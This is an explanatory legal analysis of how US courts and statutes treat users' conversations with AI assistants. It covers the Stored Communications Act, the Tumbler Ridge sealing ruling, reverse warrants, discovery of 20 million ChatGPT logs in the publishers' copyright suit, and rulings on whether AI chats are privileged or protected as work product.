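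Providers use conversations for their own purposes, such as training models. The California Court of Appeal held in 2024 that the Stored Communications Act did not restrict Snap and Meta because they accessed their customers' content for their own business purposes. On the same reasoning, the Act's ban on disclosure would not apply to most consumer AI assistants either. Protection might even depend on a user's settings, if a court decided that opting out of training gave the company less access.

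The California Supreme Court agreed to review that decision, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Snap Inc. v. Superior Court of San Diego County* (2025) lists the case as pending. The Chamber, a business lobby, filed a brief supporting the companies in February 2025. It argued that the Act still applies when a business can access stored messages for legitimate purposes, and that a contrary ruling would expose firms to burdensome demands. The court's decision will not bind federal judges, who have final authority to interpret federal statutes.

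Other lawyers already assume that users will lose this argument. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* argues that consumer chatbots, unlike email, likely fall outside the Act's protection. It cites an order that made OpenAI give millions of anonymised conversations to its opponents in a copyright suit. That order is weak evidence of what someone who is not suing the company can demand about a named person, because OpenAI was itself the defendant and the conversations had no names attached.

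### The Tumbler Ridge ruling

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She shot her mother and younger brother at home and six others at the local secondary school. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, but she had set up another. Survivors, witnesses and the provincial government are now suing OpenAI for negligence in a federal court in California.

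OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT under seal. The public can normally read what parties file in American courts, and anyone who wants secrecy must give specific and compelling reasons. OpenAI cited privacy law in British Columbia, a continuing police investigation and the Stored Communications Act. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports Corley's ruling of 3 December. Neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it. Corley called the reference to Canadian privacy law "vague" and found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT.

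Corley ordered the release of the logs on 8 December with narrow redactions, which the plaintiffs had requested. Conversations about making explosives and other weapons stay sealed for now, and the parties have 14 days to discuss a narrower proposal for them. She refused to hide possible sexual material involving a minor, because ChatGPT's replies to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems are central to the suits. Many of the exchanges had already appeared in the magazine Mother Jones.

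Corley put the burden on OpenAI and found that the company had not met it. She did not hold that the Act excludes chatbots, so a provider with a fuller argument might still persuade her or another judge. Other courts do not have to follow her ruling. The dispute was also about whether the public could read material already before the court, not whether a provider must produce it.

Even so, lawyers are likely to cite the ruling in the courts that matter most to OpenAI's users. Under OpenAI's rules for civil requests, published in April 2026, a litigant must use a subpoena or order from the Santa Clara Superior Court or the federal court for the Northern District of California, where Corley sits, or have a California court adopt one from another state.

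### If other courts agree

If the Act did not cover AI assistants, people in private lawsuits would gain the most. Email providers can generally refuse a civil subpoena for the contents of messages, but AI providers would lose that defence. A husband in a custody dispute could subpoena OpenAI for what his wife told ChatGPT about her drinking, and the subpoena might reach chats she had deleted that were still on the server.

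A judge could still cancel or narrow a subpoena that was irrelevant, too broad or aimed at privileged material. *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records, Ruling AI Logs Are Protected* (The Law Reporters, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Justice Rhonda Fischer of Nassau County, New York, canceled a subpoena for one user's ChatGPT records because they were legal research and preparation for a lawsuit. Her reasoning would not help the wife in the custody dispute, whose chats about drinking had nothing to do with preparing a case.

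OpenAI says it will tell users about civil requests where it legally can and may object if the litigant has not first tried to get the data from the user. It also says it will produce only what the law permits, which is a strong promise only if the Act applies.

Police would have less to gain, since *Chatrie* makes it risky to rely on a subpoena for contents. An agency that did so could lose the evidence if a court later found that it had needed a warrant. But an agency that persuaded a judge that the third-party doctrine covers prompts would no longer face a statutory obstacle. Officials would also lose the Act's preservation demands, gag orders and nationwide warrants, and would have to find other legal grounds for each.

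The ban on voluntary disclosure would also no longer apply. A provider outside the Act would be bound only by its own privacy policy, its contracts and any applicable consumer protection or state privacy laws.

### Finding a user by what she typed

The warrant for the administrator of the dark-web sites sought to identify a person from a piece of text. That makes it a kind of reverse warrant, in which police ask a provider to find unknown users who match a description. Pfefferkorn considers it narrow enough because the agents had strong reasons to suspect the man they were describing, and it is very unlikely that anyone else had entered the same prompt and received the same long replies. She contrasts it with a request for everyone who searched for an address before a fire there, which might turn up the arsonist but also party guests and someone delivering pizza.

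If OpenAI can find one account from a prompt, it can presumably list every account that entered that prompt. Nobody outside the company knows how far back it can search or how much work a search takes. OpenAI's policy requires officials to identify an account unambiguously, so a request for everyone who typed a given phrase would violate it. Pfefferkorn wants OpenAI to refuse such demands from the start. After Google began to comply with geofence warrants, they grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States.

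In 2023, Google resisted a Justice Department warrant for the identities of hundreds of people who had searched for the Democratic and Republican party headquarters in Washington before someone planted pipe bombs there on the eve of the January 2021 Capitol riot. Google had cooperated with earlier warrants in the case, but it called this one "grossly overbroad" and argued that innocent people would come under suspicion because of political searches. Bloomberg Government's *Google's Secret Warrant Fight Over DOJ Pipe Bomb Probe Revealed* (2026) made the dispute public in June 2026. Until then, the people whose searches were at issue did not know about the case and depended on Google's lawyers to contest the warrant.

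Courts disagree about whether reverse warrants are lawful. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled that a geofence warrant was a general warrant, which the Fourth Amendment prohibits because it lets officers search for evidence as they please. *Chatrie* settled that a geofence request is a search but left open whether a warrant can properly authorise one. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, argues that the Stored Communications Act probably does not authorise reverse searches. In May 2026 the Congressional Research Service found no binding federal decision on a reverse warrant for chatbot data.

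People write more to an AI assistant than they type into a search box, so investigators can describe what they want precisely and are less likely to catch strangers who happened to use the same words. But when an innocent person is caught, their prompts reveal more about them. Someone who searches for the address of an abortion clinic leaves little sign of why, whereas someone who asks ChatGPT about it may explain her whole situation. Pfefferkorn asks whether OpenAI would fight a warrant based on prompts about protests, abortion or a lack of legal immigration status.

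The memory store could make broader searches easier because it already sorts what users have said into short notes about them. An agency might one day ask for every user whose notes mention a particular drug or a planned trip to a particular town. That request would be much more like the pipe bomb warrant than the warrant for the Sherlock Holmes prompt.

### Reports that nobody requested

Providers also send information to the authorities on their own initiative, far more often than in response to government requests. OpenAI made 126,597 reports of suspected child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026, more than 800 for every government request for user content. Anthropic made 15,079. The reports go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit clearinghouse that passes them to police.

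Software finds most of this material. Of Anthropic's reports, 12,614 came from matching uploaded files against digital fingerprints of known abuse images, and another 2,018 came from a classifier that flagged images nobody had catalogued before. Anthropic lists 193 more under other kinds of exploitation, such as grooming or trafficking, and does not break down the rest. The Fourth Amendment does not restrict a private company that searches its own servers, so the company needs no warrant, and the police can use its report to apply for one.

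Federal law requires electronic communication services and remote computing services to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know of it. The Stored Communications Act uses the same two categories. If a court held that AI assistants are neither, it would cast doubt on the reporting duty as well as the Act's privacy protection. Companies could still report voluntarily, but the overlap gives judges a reason to hesitate before ruling that way.

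Federal law imposes no comparable duty for threats of violence. The Act permits but does not require a provider to disclose conversations to the authorities if it believes in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious injury, and the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic follow that rule. OpenAI disclosed data in response to only one of the ten emergency requests it received from officials in the second half of 2025, which suggests that it doesn't automatically accept their claims of danger. Those figures exclude warnings that the company volunteers, so they don't show how often it contacts the police about a user who seems violent.

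OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar's first account eight months before the shootings and did not tell the police. Altman later wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry" for this. If the negligence suits succeed, providers will have a strong financial reason to report more users, including some who were only writing fiction or venting anger. A company that fails to report a killer may face a ruinous lawsuit, while a user reported by mistake would have trouble proving a loss that a court could compensate.

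## What happens to users' conversations when the provider itself is sued?

When someone sues an AI provider, the company has to produce relevant evidence from its files, which consist largely of other people's conversations. Lawyers can receive a user's chats without suspecting her of anything, and she may never hear about the lawsuit.

The leading example is the copyright litigation against OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in the federal court in Manhattan. The Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, sued OpenAI in September 2023, and The New York Times sued both companies that December. A dozen similar cases came together before Judge Sidney Stein in April 2025 (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). Magistrate Judge Ona Wang supervises discovery. Parties can ask Stein to overturn her decisions, but he can do so only if they are clearly wrong or contrary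 to law.

The publishers allege that OpenAI copied their articles to train its models and that ChatGPT reproduces the articles for people who have not paid. Conversation logs are the obvious place to look for such reproductions. They also bear on OpenAI's defence of fair use, a US doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. OpenAI argues, as part of that defence, that people mostly use ChatGPT for purposes unrelated to the publishers' work.

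### The order to stop deleting

In January 2025 the publishers asked Wang to make OpenAI keep every conversation, including those that users deleted. She refused but asked whether OpenAI could set the deleted chats aside or make them anonymous. By May she still had no clear answer, and the publishers had told her that the number of deleted chats was large. On 13 May, Wang's two-page *Order* (2025) directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all the log data it would otherwise delete, even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it.

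Wang feared that deletion might destroy the most useful evidence. She imagined a user who gets Times articles out of ChatGPT without paying, hears about the lawsuit and then has his searches deleted. If many people did that, the surviving chats would show less copying than had taken place. Wang repeated the example on 16 May, when she refused to reconsider.

OpenAI objected that this was speculation. It said the publishers had no evidence that anybody deleted chats for that reason, and that it already had tens of billions of conversations for them to sample. It added that they had obtained copied text only with contrived prompts, including a threat to murder a kitten unless the model completed an article. Stein upheld the order on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he found it a "permissible inference" that some users would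 delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. The publishers did not have to show that deleted chats differed from the rest. OpenAI had proposed a way to test for a difference, and Wang told the parties to pursue it, but her order stayed in force in the meantime.

According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, along with most business customers who connect their own software to OpenAI's models. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu versions, or business customers whose contracts stop OpenAI from storing their prompts. Whether a user could still delete a chat therefore depended on the type of account, not on how sensitive the chat was.

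If the woman who told ChatGPT about her diabetes had deleted that chat in June 2025, it would have disappeared from her screen. But instead of erasing it within 30 days as promised, OpenAI would have moved a copy to a separate store that only a small legal and security team could access. Wang's order concerned logs and did not mention saved memories, so she could presumably still have erased the memory.

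The order also conflicted with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right to have their data erased, with exceptions. One exception covers legal obligations, but only those under EU or member-state law, so an American court order does not qualify. Another covers data needed for legal claims. OpenAI said that it had to follow the law and that the Times' demand did not fit its privacy standards, but it did not say that it was breaking the regulation.

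The two sides negotiated an end to the order, and Wang approved their agreement on 9 October 2025. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan report in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* that OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended as of 26 September. The agreement excluded conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Elsewhere, OpenAI had to keep the data it had already set aside. It also had to continue preserving data from particular accounts. Willison (2025) notes in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* that the Times had flagged these accounts.

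OpenAI describes the remaining store as "limited historical" data from April to September 2025. It probably starts in April because chats users deleted in the middle of that month were still awaiting erasure when Wang issued her order. OpenAI has promised not to hand the data over "at this time" and has given no date for deleting it.

### From 1.4 billion conversations to 20 million

The preservation order only stopped OpenAI from erasing chats. The publishers had to ask separately to see any, and the sample they obtained came from an earlier period. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, the sample covers consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024 and leaves out temporary chats, Enterprise accounts and deleted chats, so it contains none of the deleted chats that Wang's order had saved.

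Both sides accepted that they would need a sample. OpenAI compresses old conversations and moves them to offline storage, where only details such as the date remain searchable. It said it would have to decompress billions of conversations to find every mention of The New York Times. The publishers proposed a sample of 1.4 billion in May 2025, then asked Wang for 120 million, and finally accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. They wanted a large sample because, by their own estimate, only one to six conversations in 100,000 would bear on their claims. That implies 200 to 1,200 conversations in a sample of 20 million, and six times as many in 120 million.

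In August the publishers picked nearly 20 million conversations from a list that OpenAI had supplied, and OpenAI began to unpack them and remove identifying details. In October the two sides discovered that they disagreed about what OpenAI would hand over. The publishers expected the whole sample, but OpenAI offered only the conversations that a search linked to the publishers' work. The search would have used keywords and n-gram matching, which looks for runs of words that also occur in an article. To study how people use ChatGPT in general, the parties would have relied on classifiers, software that sorts conversations by type without anyone reading them. The publishers accused OpenAI of breaking an agreement, and OpenAI replied that none had existed.

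OpenAI had a good argument that at least 99.99% of the sample was irrelevant to whether ChatGPT had copied anyone's articles. But its own defence weakened that argument, because if OpenAI wants credit for the harmless things people do with ChatGPT, its opponents have a fair claim to check what those things are. A filtered set would also have left OpenAI in charge of the search. As the law blog Data Privacy and Security Insider points out, an opponent who sees only the results cannot easily verify that they are complete or test a different theory.

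On 7 November Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations. She cited a California case in which music publishers had obtained five million prompts and replies from Anthropic. OpenAI responded that Anthropic had offered its sample voluntarily, so the judge there had not needed to weigh users' privacy. In early December Wang refused to reconsider her order.

Stein affirmed Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. The ABA Journal article *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his finding that she had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance. He accepted that conversations without any copied text could still be relevant to fair use. He found no authority requiring a judge to choose the least burdensome form of discovery or to explain why she had rejected OpenAI's alternative. Because he reviewed the orders only for clear error, his ruling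 does not mean that another judge would have to strike the same balance.

OpenAI's best precedent was *SEC v. Rajaratnam* (2010). The federal appeals court for New York stopped the financial regulator from obtaining thousands of wiretapped calls until a judge had limited them to relevant ones, because the calls involved hundreds of innocent people. Stein found that case different because investigators had recorded the calls secretly and perhaps illegally, whereas ChatGPT's users had given OpenAI their words voluntarily. His reasoning resembles the third-party doctrine. *Chatrie*, decided five months later, limited that doctrine only for searches by the government, so it gives users little help when a newspaper seeks their conversations in a lawsuit.

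OpenAI also told Wang that no court would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages. For email, the Stored Communications Act would be much of the reason. Neither of OpenAI's main objections relied on the Act, so the judges did not have to decide whether it covers ChatGPT. OpenAI did invoke the Act when it tried to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations sealed, but it did not persuade the court.

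### What de-identification and secrecy leave exposed

Stein and Wang counted three protections for users: the small size of the sample compared with tens of billions of conversations, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order. A protective order is a court order that limits who may see evidence and what they may do with it.

De-identification means removing the details that tie a record to a person. It works well on a spreadsheet, where someone can delete the column of names, but less well on conversations, where identifying details can appear anywhere in the text. OpenAI's software removes names, contact details and identifying numbers, but the company's witnesses swore that it was not designed to remove private facts such as medical details or trading strategies. A user might write that she is the only vet in a town of 900, that her husband is the mayor and that he has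 started drinking again. Anyone from the town could identify her from that message, even with her name and telephone number removed.

OpenAI reminded the court that in 2006 the internet company AOL published the searches of 650,000 users with their names removed, and two Times reporters identified one of them. The comparison is imperfect because AOL grouped each person's searches together, while a random sample is likely to contain few conversations from any one user. Memory features weaken the protection that random sampling gives, since some of the later replies in the sample may repeat facts that the user mentioned in other conversations.

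Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025) reports that the protective order in this case allows only the publishers' lawyers and expert analysts to see the logs, and bars them from disclosing the logs without permission or using them commercially. Ryan Kriger, a former privacy lawyer at the Federal Trade Commission, said he could not imagine that the lawyers would try to identify anyone. Matthew Sag, who teaches AI law at Emory University, warned against over-dramatising a transfer meant for analysis, not publication.

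They are probably right about the lawyers' intentions, but a protective order cannot undo the disclosure. Strangers still receive the text, as the appeals court in *Rajaratnam* pointed out when it held that such an order was not enough. A copy also exists outside the provider's control, where a careless expert or a hacker could expose it.

Removing more text protects users better but can make the evidence useless. In early 2026 the publishers complained that OpenAI had redacted the addresses of the publishers' own websites, according to MediaPost's *Publishers Ask Judge To Sanction OpenAI*. They later counted about 19 billion automated redactions in the sample, or roughly 950 per conversation, and called the result unusable.

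### One user's chances of being in the sample

The lawyer Andrew Lee (2026), in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, puts the sample at 0.5% of the conversations OpenAI had preserved. If OpenAI drew the sample at random, a user with 200 preserved conversations had about a 63% chance of having at least one in it (1 − 0.995^200).

This calculation assumes that each conversation had the same, independent chance of selection and that all 200 were eligible, meaning none was deleted, temporary or from outside the two years. The first assumption is doubtful because the publishers chose the conversations from a list. The 0.5% is also doubtful because it implies a total of four billion conversations, while the court spoke of tens of billions. If the total were 40 billion, the share would be 0.05% and the user's chance would fall to about 10%.

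| Eligible conversations | Chance that at least one is in the sample, if it is 0.5% of the total | Chance if it is 0.05% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 75 (the median in Zaman and Hoque's study) | 31% | 4% |
| 200 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 39% |

The chance that a person will read the conversation is far smaller. Reading the sample at one conversation a minute, day and night, would take one person 38 years, so software will do nearly all the reading.

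### Eighty-eight million more

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, more than four times as many as before. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that they date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles. The publishers had good reason to want them, because later logs cannot show how often the model copied text without the filter. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes the logs as anonymous and "recently discovered". Wang left the privacy safeguards to a confidential settlement conference, so users could not find out what protections the parties were discussing.

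The publishers had also asked Wang to punish OpenAI for its handling of the evidence, but she put off that decision. They filed a much longer request on 9 July. *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026) accuses the company of deleting or compressing billions of conversations, replacing millions of those the publishers had chosen, and misrepresenting its ability to search its data. *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports the publishers' claim that OpenAI already had two de-identified collections, of about 10 million and 78 million conversations, before the litigation began, and had searched them while it developed the filter. The two add up to about 88 million, so they are presumably the logs that Wang ordered in March.

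If the accusation is true, OpenAI had already searched users' conversations for its own purposes when it opposed a search of them as difficult and risky for privacy. OpenAI denies the accusation and says the publishers are trying to get conversations unrelated to the case.

*News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that the publishers want OpenAI to pay some of their legal fees. They also want the court to bar some of OpenAI's evidence and find that the deleted logs may have contained large amounts of copied journalism. Such a finding would make deletion legally risky for every provider that expects a lawsuit, even when a user requests it. *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026), a post on the AI copyright blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, reports that Wang responded by telling the parties to propose a timetable for further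 briefs. She does not appear to have ruled since.

Microsoft users' conversations could also be handed over. After Stein's ruling in January, the publishers pressed for Copilot logs and the recovery of deleted ChatGPT conversations, according to the Ars Technica article *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*.

OpenAI now relies on the sample it fought to withhold. In a brief of 23 October 2026, it told Stein that its expert had found 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million conversations, or about one in 830,000. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the publishers' experts found similarly tiny rates. The 24 reproductions are well below the 200 to 1,200 relevant conversations implied by the publishers' early estimate, which may have counted more than verbatim copying. The publishers also say OpenAI altered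 the sample.

The publishers have asked Stein to rule in their favour without a trial, but only on the training of the models. The request does not cover the copying in ChatGPT's replies, which they had wanted to use the logs to prove. Stein has not yet decided.

### The users who were not in court

A user tried to intervene, that is, to join the lawsuit as an outsider whose interests were at stake. In the motion, the user accused the publishers of "overreaching into the private affairs of third parties". According to OpenAI's objection of June 2025, Wang denied the motion on procedural grounds, so there was no ruling on what rights users have in such a case.

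Users have no way of knowing whether their chats are in the 20 million sample. Once OpenAI has de-identified the chats by removing names, nobody can easily notify the people concerned. A user whose chat contains legal advice or a trade secret cannot object to its disclosure, because she does not know the publishers have it.

Users were not in court, so OpenAI was left to speak for them. Its interests only partly matched theirs, because a company accused of copying also benefits when its opponents see fewer conversations. Sag called OpenAI's privacy argument a reasonable public relations reaction but not a reasonable legal one. Kriger said that a company that really cared about privacy would not have collected so much data to begin with, which is an argument for keeping data for less time. Users who value their chat history might disagree with him.

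The publishers' interests also deserve weight, because they cannot prove what ChatGPT told its users without records that only OpenAI holds. If OpenAI could delete those records whenever users asked, it might delete the proof. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes the publishers' complaint that "the evidence is in OpenAI's training data sets and ChatGPT output logs". People who sue over a chatbot's part in a suicide need the same kind of record. If users' privacy always defeated discovery, providers would be protected from claims by many of the people they harm.

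OpenAI also demanded the logs of ChatExplorer, an internal Times tool built on OpenAI's models. The newspaper argued that they contained confidential journalistic work, and Wang refused to make it hand them over. OpenAI called this a double standard, since ordinary users also discuss confidential matters with ChatGPT. The two sets of logs may differ in how much they matter to the case, but their writers were also in different positions, because the Times knew about the demand and had lawyers to contest it.

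The federal appeals court for New York has held that a trial judge must protect people outside a case, since they are usually not there to object. In the OpenAI litigation, after hearing from OpenAI and the publishers, Wang acknowledged that users' privacy interests were "sincere" but found that producing the logs would place little burden on users. American bankruptcy law allows an independent person to advise the court when a company sells its customers' data, but discovery rules do not require a judge to appoint anyone to speak for users.

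## Are conversations with an AI assistant privileged now?

American courts do not recognise a privilege specific to conversations with an AI assistant. Users who want to keep their chats out of evidence have relied on attorney-client privilege, which covers confidential talks with a lawyer, and on work-product protection, which covers material prepared for a lawsuit. No court appears to have accepted attorney-client privilege for a user's own chats, but several have accepted work-product protection since February 2026.

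### What the two protections cover

Attorney-client privilege protects communications that are between a client and her lawyer, kept confidential, and made to get or give legal advice. Whoever claims the privilege must prove all three elements, and judges read it narrowly because it hides relevant evidence. If a woman writes to her lawyer that she had been drinking before a car accident, the other side cannot get the letter, though it can still ask her under oath whether she had been drinking. She normally loses the privilege if she shows the letter to a friend. Under a 1961 decision, *United States v. Kovel*, she can safely share it with someone who helps the lawyer advise her, such as an accountant who explains her books. Sending her lawyer an old diary does not make the diary privileged.

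The Supreme Court recognised work-product protection in *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947) so that lawyers could prepare cases in private. In federal civil cases, Rule 26(b)(3) now protects documents that a party or her representative prepares "in anticipation of litigation or for trial". This protection is weaker than attorney-client privilege in that an opponent can overcome it by showing a substantial need for the material and no reasonable way to get the equivalent. A lawyer's own opinions and strategy are much harder for an opponent to get. But work-product protection is harder to lose than the privilege. A party who shows the material to a friend usually keeps the protection, but loses it by giving the material to the opponent or to someone likely to pass it on.

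### Heppner and the 31 documents

Bradley Heppner was an executive at several companies, including the publicly traded GWG Holdings, and federal prosecutors accused him of defrauding its investors of more than $150 million. In 2025, after he had received a grand jury subpoena and knew he was the target of the investigation, he used Claude to write reports on what he might argue in his defence. His lawyers had not asked him to. FBI agents arrested him that November, searched his home and seized papers and devices containing about 31 documents that recorded his exchanges with Claude. The prosecutors agreed not to read the documents until a judge had ruled on them.

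Judge Jed Rakoff ruled for the prosecutors at a hearing on 10 February 2026 and gave his reasons a week later. Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, first noted that Claude is not a lawyer, which he thought was enough to defeat the claim of privilege. Some commentators had compared an AI assistant to an online word processor, a tool rather than a correspondent. Rakoff replied that using a word processor does not make a document privileged either. He added that every recognised privilege depends on "a trusting human relationship", a phrase from the legal scholar Ira Robbins.

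This reply does not fully answer the argument. A client who types notes for her lawyer in an online word processor claims privilege because the notes are for her lawyer, not because of the software. Heppner's lawyers made much the same claim, since he had written the documents in order to talk to them, had included things they told him and had later shared the contents with them. Rakoff distinguished Heppner's documents from a client's confidential notes for his lawyer because Heppner had first given the equivalent of his notes to a third party. The first ground therefore depends heavily on the second, which is whether the exchange with Claude was confidential.

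Rakoff decided that Heppner's conversations with Claude were not confidential, mainly because of Anthropic's privacy policy, in the version dated 19 February 2025. In it, Anthropic told users that it collects their prompts and Claude's replies, uses them for training and may disclose them to third parties, including regulators. It also reserved a right to disclose personal data in connection with disputes or litigation, which Rakoff read as applying even without a subpoena. He cited Judge Stein's ruling on the 20 million ChatGPT logs, made a month earlier, for the view that users have no substantial privacy interest in conversations they voluntarily gave the provider. By the same reasoning, Heppner gave up any privilege in what his lawyers had told him when he typed it into Claude.

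The evidence for this ground was thin. Two partners and a colleague at the law firm Milbank, writing for Bloomberg Government, point out that prosecutors quoted the consumer policy without documents to show that it governed Heppner's account. Rakoff also ruled before the defence had filed a brief. The principle is also open to doubt. Lawyers have long typed their theories into the legal databases Westlaw and Lexis, which process every search on their own servers. Security Boulevard's *Perry Machine and the Case of the Privileged Prompt* (2026) notes that courts did not treat this as giving up privilege. The comparison is imperfect, because Rakoff relied on what Anthropic's terms permitted as well as on the presence of a third party.

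Rakoff called the third element, the purpose of the communication, a closer question. Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude for the "express purpose of talking to counsel". Because they had not told him to do so, Rakoff asked whether he was seeking legal advice from Claude itself, and held that he was not, because Claude disclaims giving any. Prosecutors had tested this by asking Claude, which replied that it was not a lawyer and recommended consulting one. That doesn't seem to settle the matter, since a disclaimer is evidence of what a product offers but only weak evidence of what a particular user wanted from it months earlier. Rakoff added that if the lawyers had directed Heppner to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as their agent under *Kovel*.

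Rakoff rejected the work-product claim because he read precedents from the federal appeals court in New York to mean that the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking. Heppner's lawyers had not asked for the reports, and they conceded that the reports had affected their strategy but did not reflect it. A magistrate judge in the same court had held in 2021 that a party's own preparations can qualify for protection without a lawyer's direction. Rakoff disagreed with her decision, which did not bind him.

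Jamie Lanphear, in *Think Before You Prompt*, a guest post for the law firm Reed Smith, points out that Rakoff never analysed Rule 26(b)(3), whose text covers a party's own material. That rule governs civil cases. Heppner's lawyers relied on the nearest criminal rule, which exempts documents "made by the defendant" from what the defence must hand over in pretrial discovery. Rakoff found it irrelevant because agents had seized the documents under a warrant. If the agents had missed the 31 documents and prosecutors had later requested them in discovery, the rule would presumably have protected them.

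Other lawyers think Rakoff was right. Orrick's *Court Rules AI Conversations Are Not Privileged* (2026) calls his reasoning sound and predicts that other courts will follow it. Heppner was convicted in May of securities fraud, wire fraud and other charges.

### Judges who protected the chats

On the day Rakoff ruled from the bench, a magistrate judge in Michigan refused to order a litigant to hand over her AI records. Sohyon Warner was suing the company Gilbarco without a lawyer, and Gilbarco wanted everything about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit. In *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc*, Anthony Patti (2026) found that Gilbarco had asked 18 days after discovery closed and that the material was barely relevant, if at all. He added that it was protected as Warner's work product in any case. She had not waived that protection by using ChatGPT, he found, because AI programs "are tools, not persons",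 and waiver requires disclosing the material to an adversary, or in a way likely to put it in an adversary's hands.

Patti would have refused the request anyway, so his remarks about AI carry less weight. The same order required Warner to sign releases for her records from two therapists and a doctor. Gilbarco could therefore seek what she had told them, but not what she had typed into ChatGPT about the case.

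A Colorado ruling on 30 March addressed *Heppner* more fully. Archie Morgan, who was suing his former employer V2X for discrimination and also had no lawyer, seemed to have put the company's confidential documents into an AI tool. In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell (2026) ordered him to tell V2X which tool he had used, because he had not shown that the name would reveal his strategy. But she held that Rule 26(b)(3) could protect what he had done with it. Before 1970 some courts had protected only lawyers' work, and the rule's drafters amended it that year to cover the parties' own work. She distinguished *Heppner* as a criminal case in which the defendant had acted apart from his lawyer, whereas a person who represents himself is both party and advocate.

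On confidentiality, she asked whether everyone with a Gmail account has given up all privacy because Google can access their messages. She cited *Warshak* and *Carpenter* for the principle that people do not lose all privacy in information by sending it through another company's system, though she accepted that the Fourth Amendment is a separate body of law. She thought the case for privacy was arguably stronger for chatbots than for email, because companies design chatbots to draw out candid and sensitive disclosures.

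Dominguez Braswell's argument works better for work product than for attorney-client privilege, which was not at issue. A user can reasonably expect that her opponent will never see her chats even though she has disclosed their contents to a third party. As Lanphear notes, V2X did not ask for Morgan's prompts, so Dominguez Braswell did not have to decide whether to protect any particular one. Damien Charlotin's database of such rulings, *AI Privilege*, lists an April decision in which another federal court, in New Mexico, adopted her reasoning for a litigant's prompts to ChatGPT and Claude.

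In June the Texas Business Court protected some of the ChatGPT conversations of Kris Tate, a non-lawyer whose side had lawyers. Tate is the principal of the plaintiff in *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*, and the defendants wanted the conversations, according to Nelson Mullins' *Everything's Bigger in Texas, Including Work Product Protection for AI Chats*. Judge Grant Dorfman read them in private and found that several were work product and that using ChatGPT had not waived the protection, but he ordered the company to produce other pages that did not qualify. Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) reports that the company also had to disclose all the discovery materials Tate had shared with ChatGPT, including any that the defendants had produced under a protective order.

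This decision is the hardest to reconcile with *Heppner*, because Tate was neither a lawyer nor representing himself. But its reach is limited. Dorfman was applying a Texas rule that expressly covers material prepared by a party, and The Texas Lawbook describes the ruling as a non-final minute entry that indicates the court's approach without settling the question.

The next day, in the New York business dispute *Assini v Hayward*, Fischer (2026) cancelled a subpoena to OpenAI for the records of John Recchio, who represented himself. The plaintiffs wanted every prompt and uploaded file he had used to draft his filings, and any other prompt that mentioned them, their company or the case. Fischer found the reasoning in *Morgan* persuasive. New York protects only material prepared "solely in anticipation of litigation", so some chats that merely mentioned the plaintiffs might not have been protected,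 but she cancelled the whole subpoena without separating them.

Some judges elsewhere share Rakoff's view of confidentiality. A British immigration tribunal remarked in November 2025 that a lawyer who puts client letters into ChatGPT places them "on the internet in the public domain" and waives privilege. That description is wrong, because ChatGPT does not publish what users type.

### Which facts change the result

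| Case | Who wrote the prompts | How the other side sought the material | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Heppner* (federal, criminal) | A defendant whose lawyers had not asked him to | Search warrant for his home | No protection |
| *Warner* (federal, civil) | A plaintiff without a lawyer | Request to her | Protected as work product |
| *Morgan* (federal, civil) | A plaintiff without a lawyer | Request to him for the tool's name | Work-product protection available, but he had to name the tool |
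| *Tate Group* (Texas) | The non-lawyer principal of a company with lawyers | Request to the company | Several chats protected, other pages produced |
| *Assini* (New York) | A defendant without a lawyer | Subpoena to OpenAI | Protected, subpoena cancelled |

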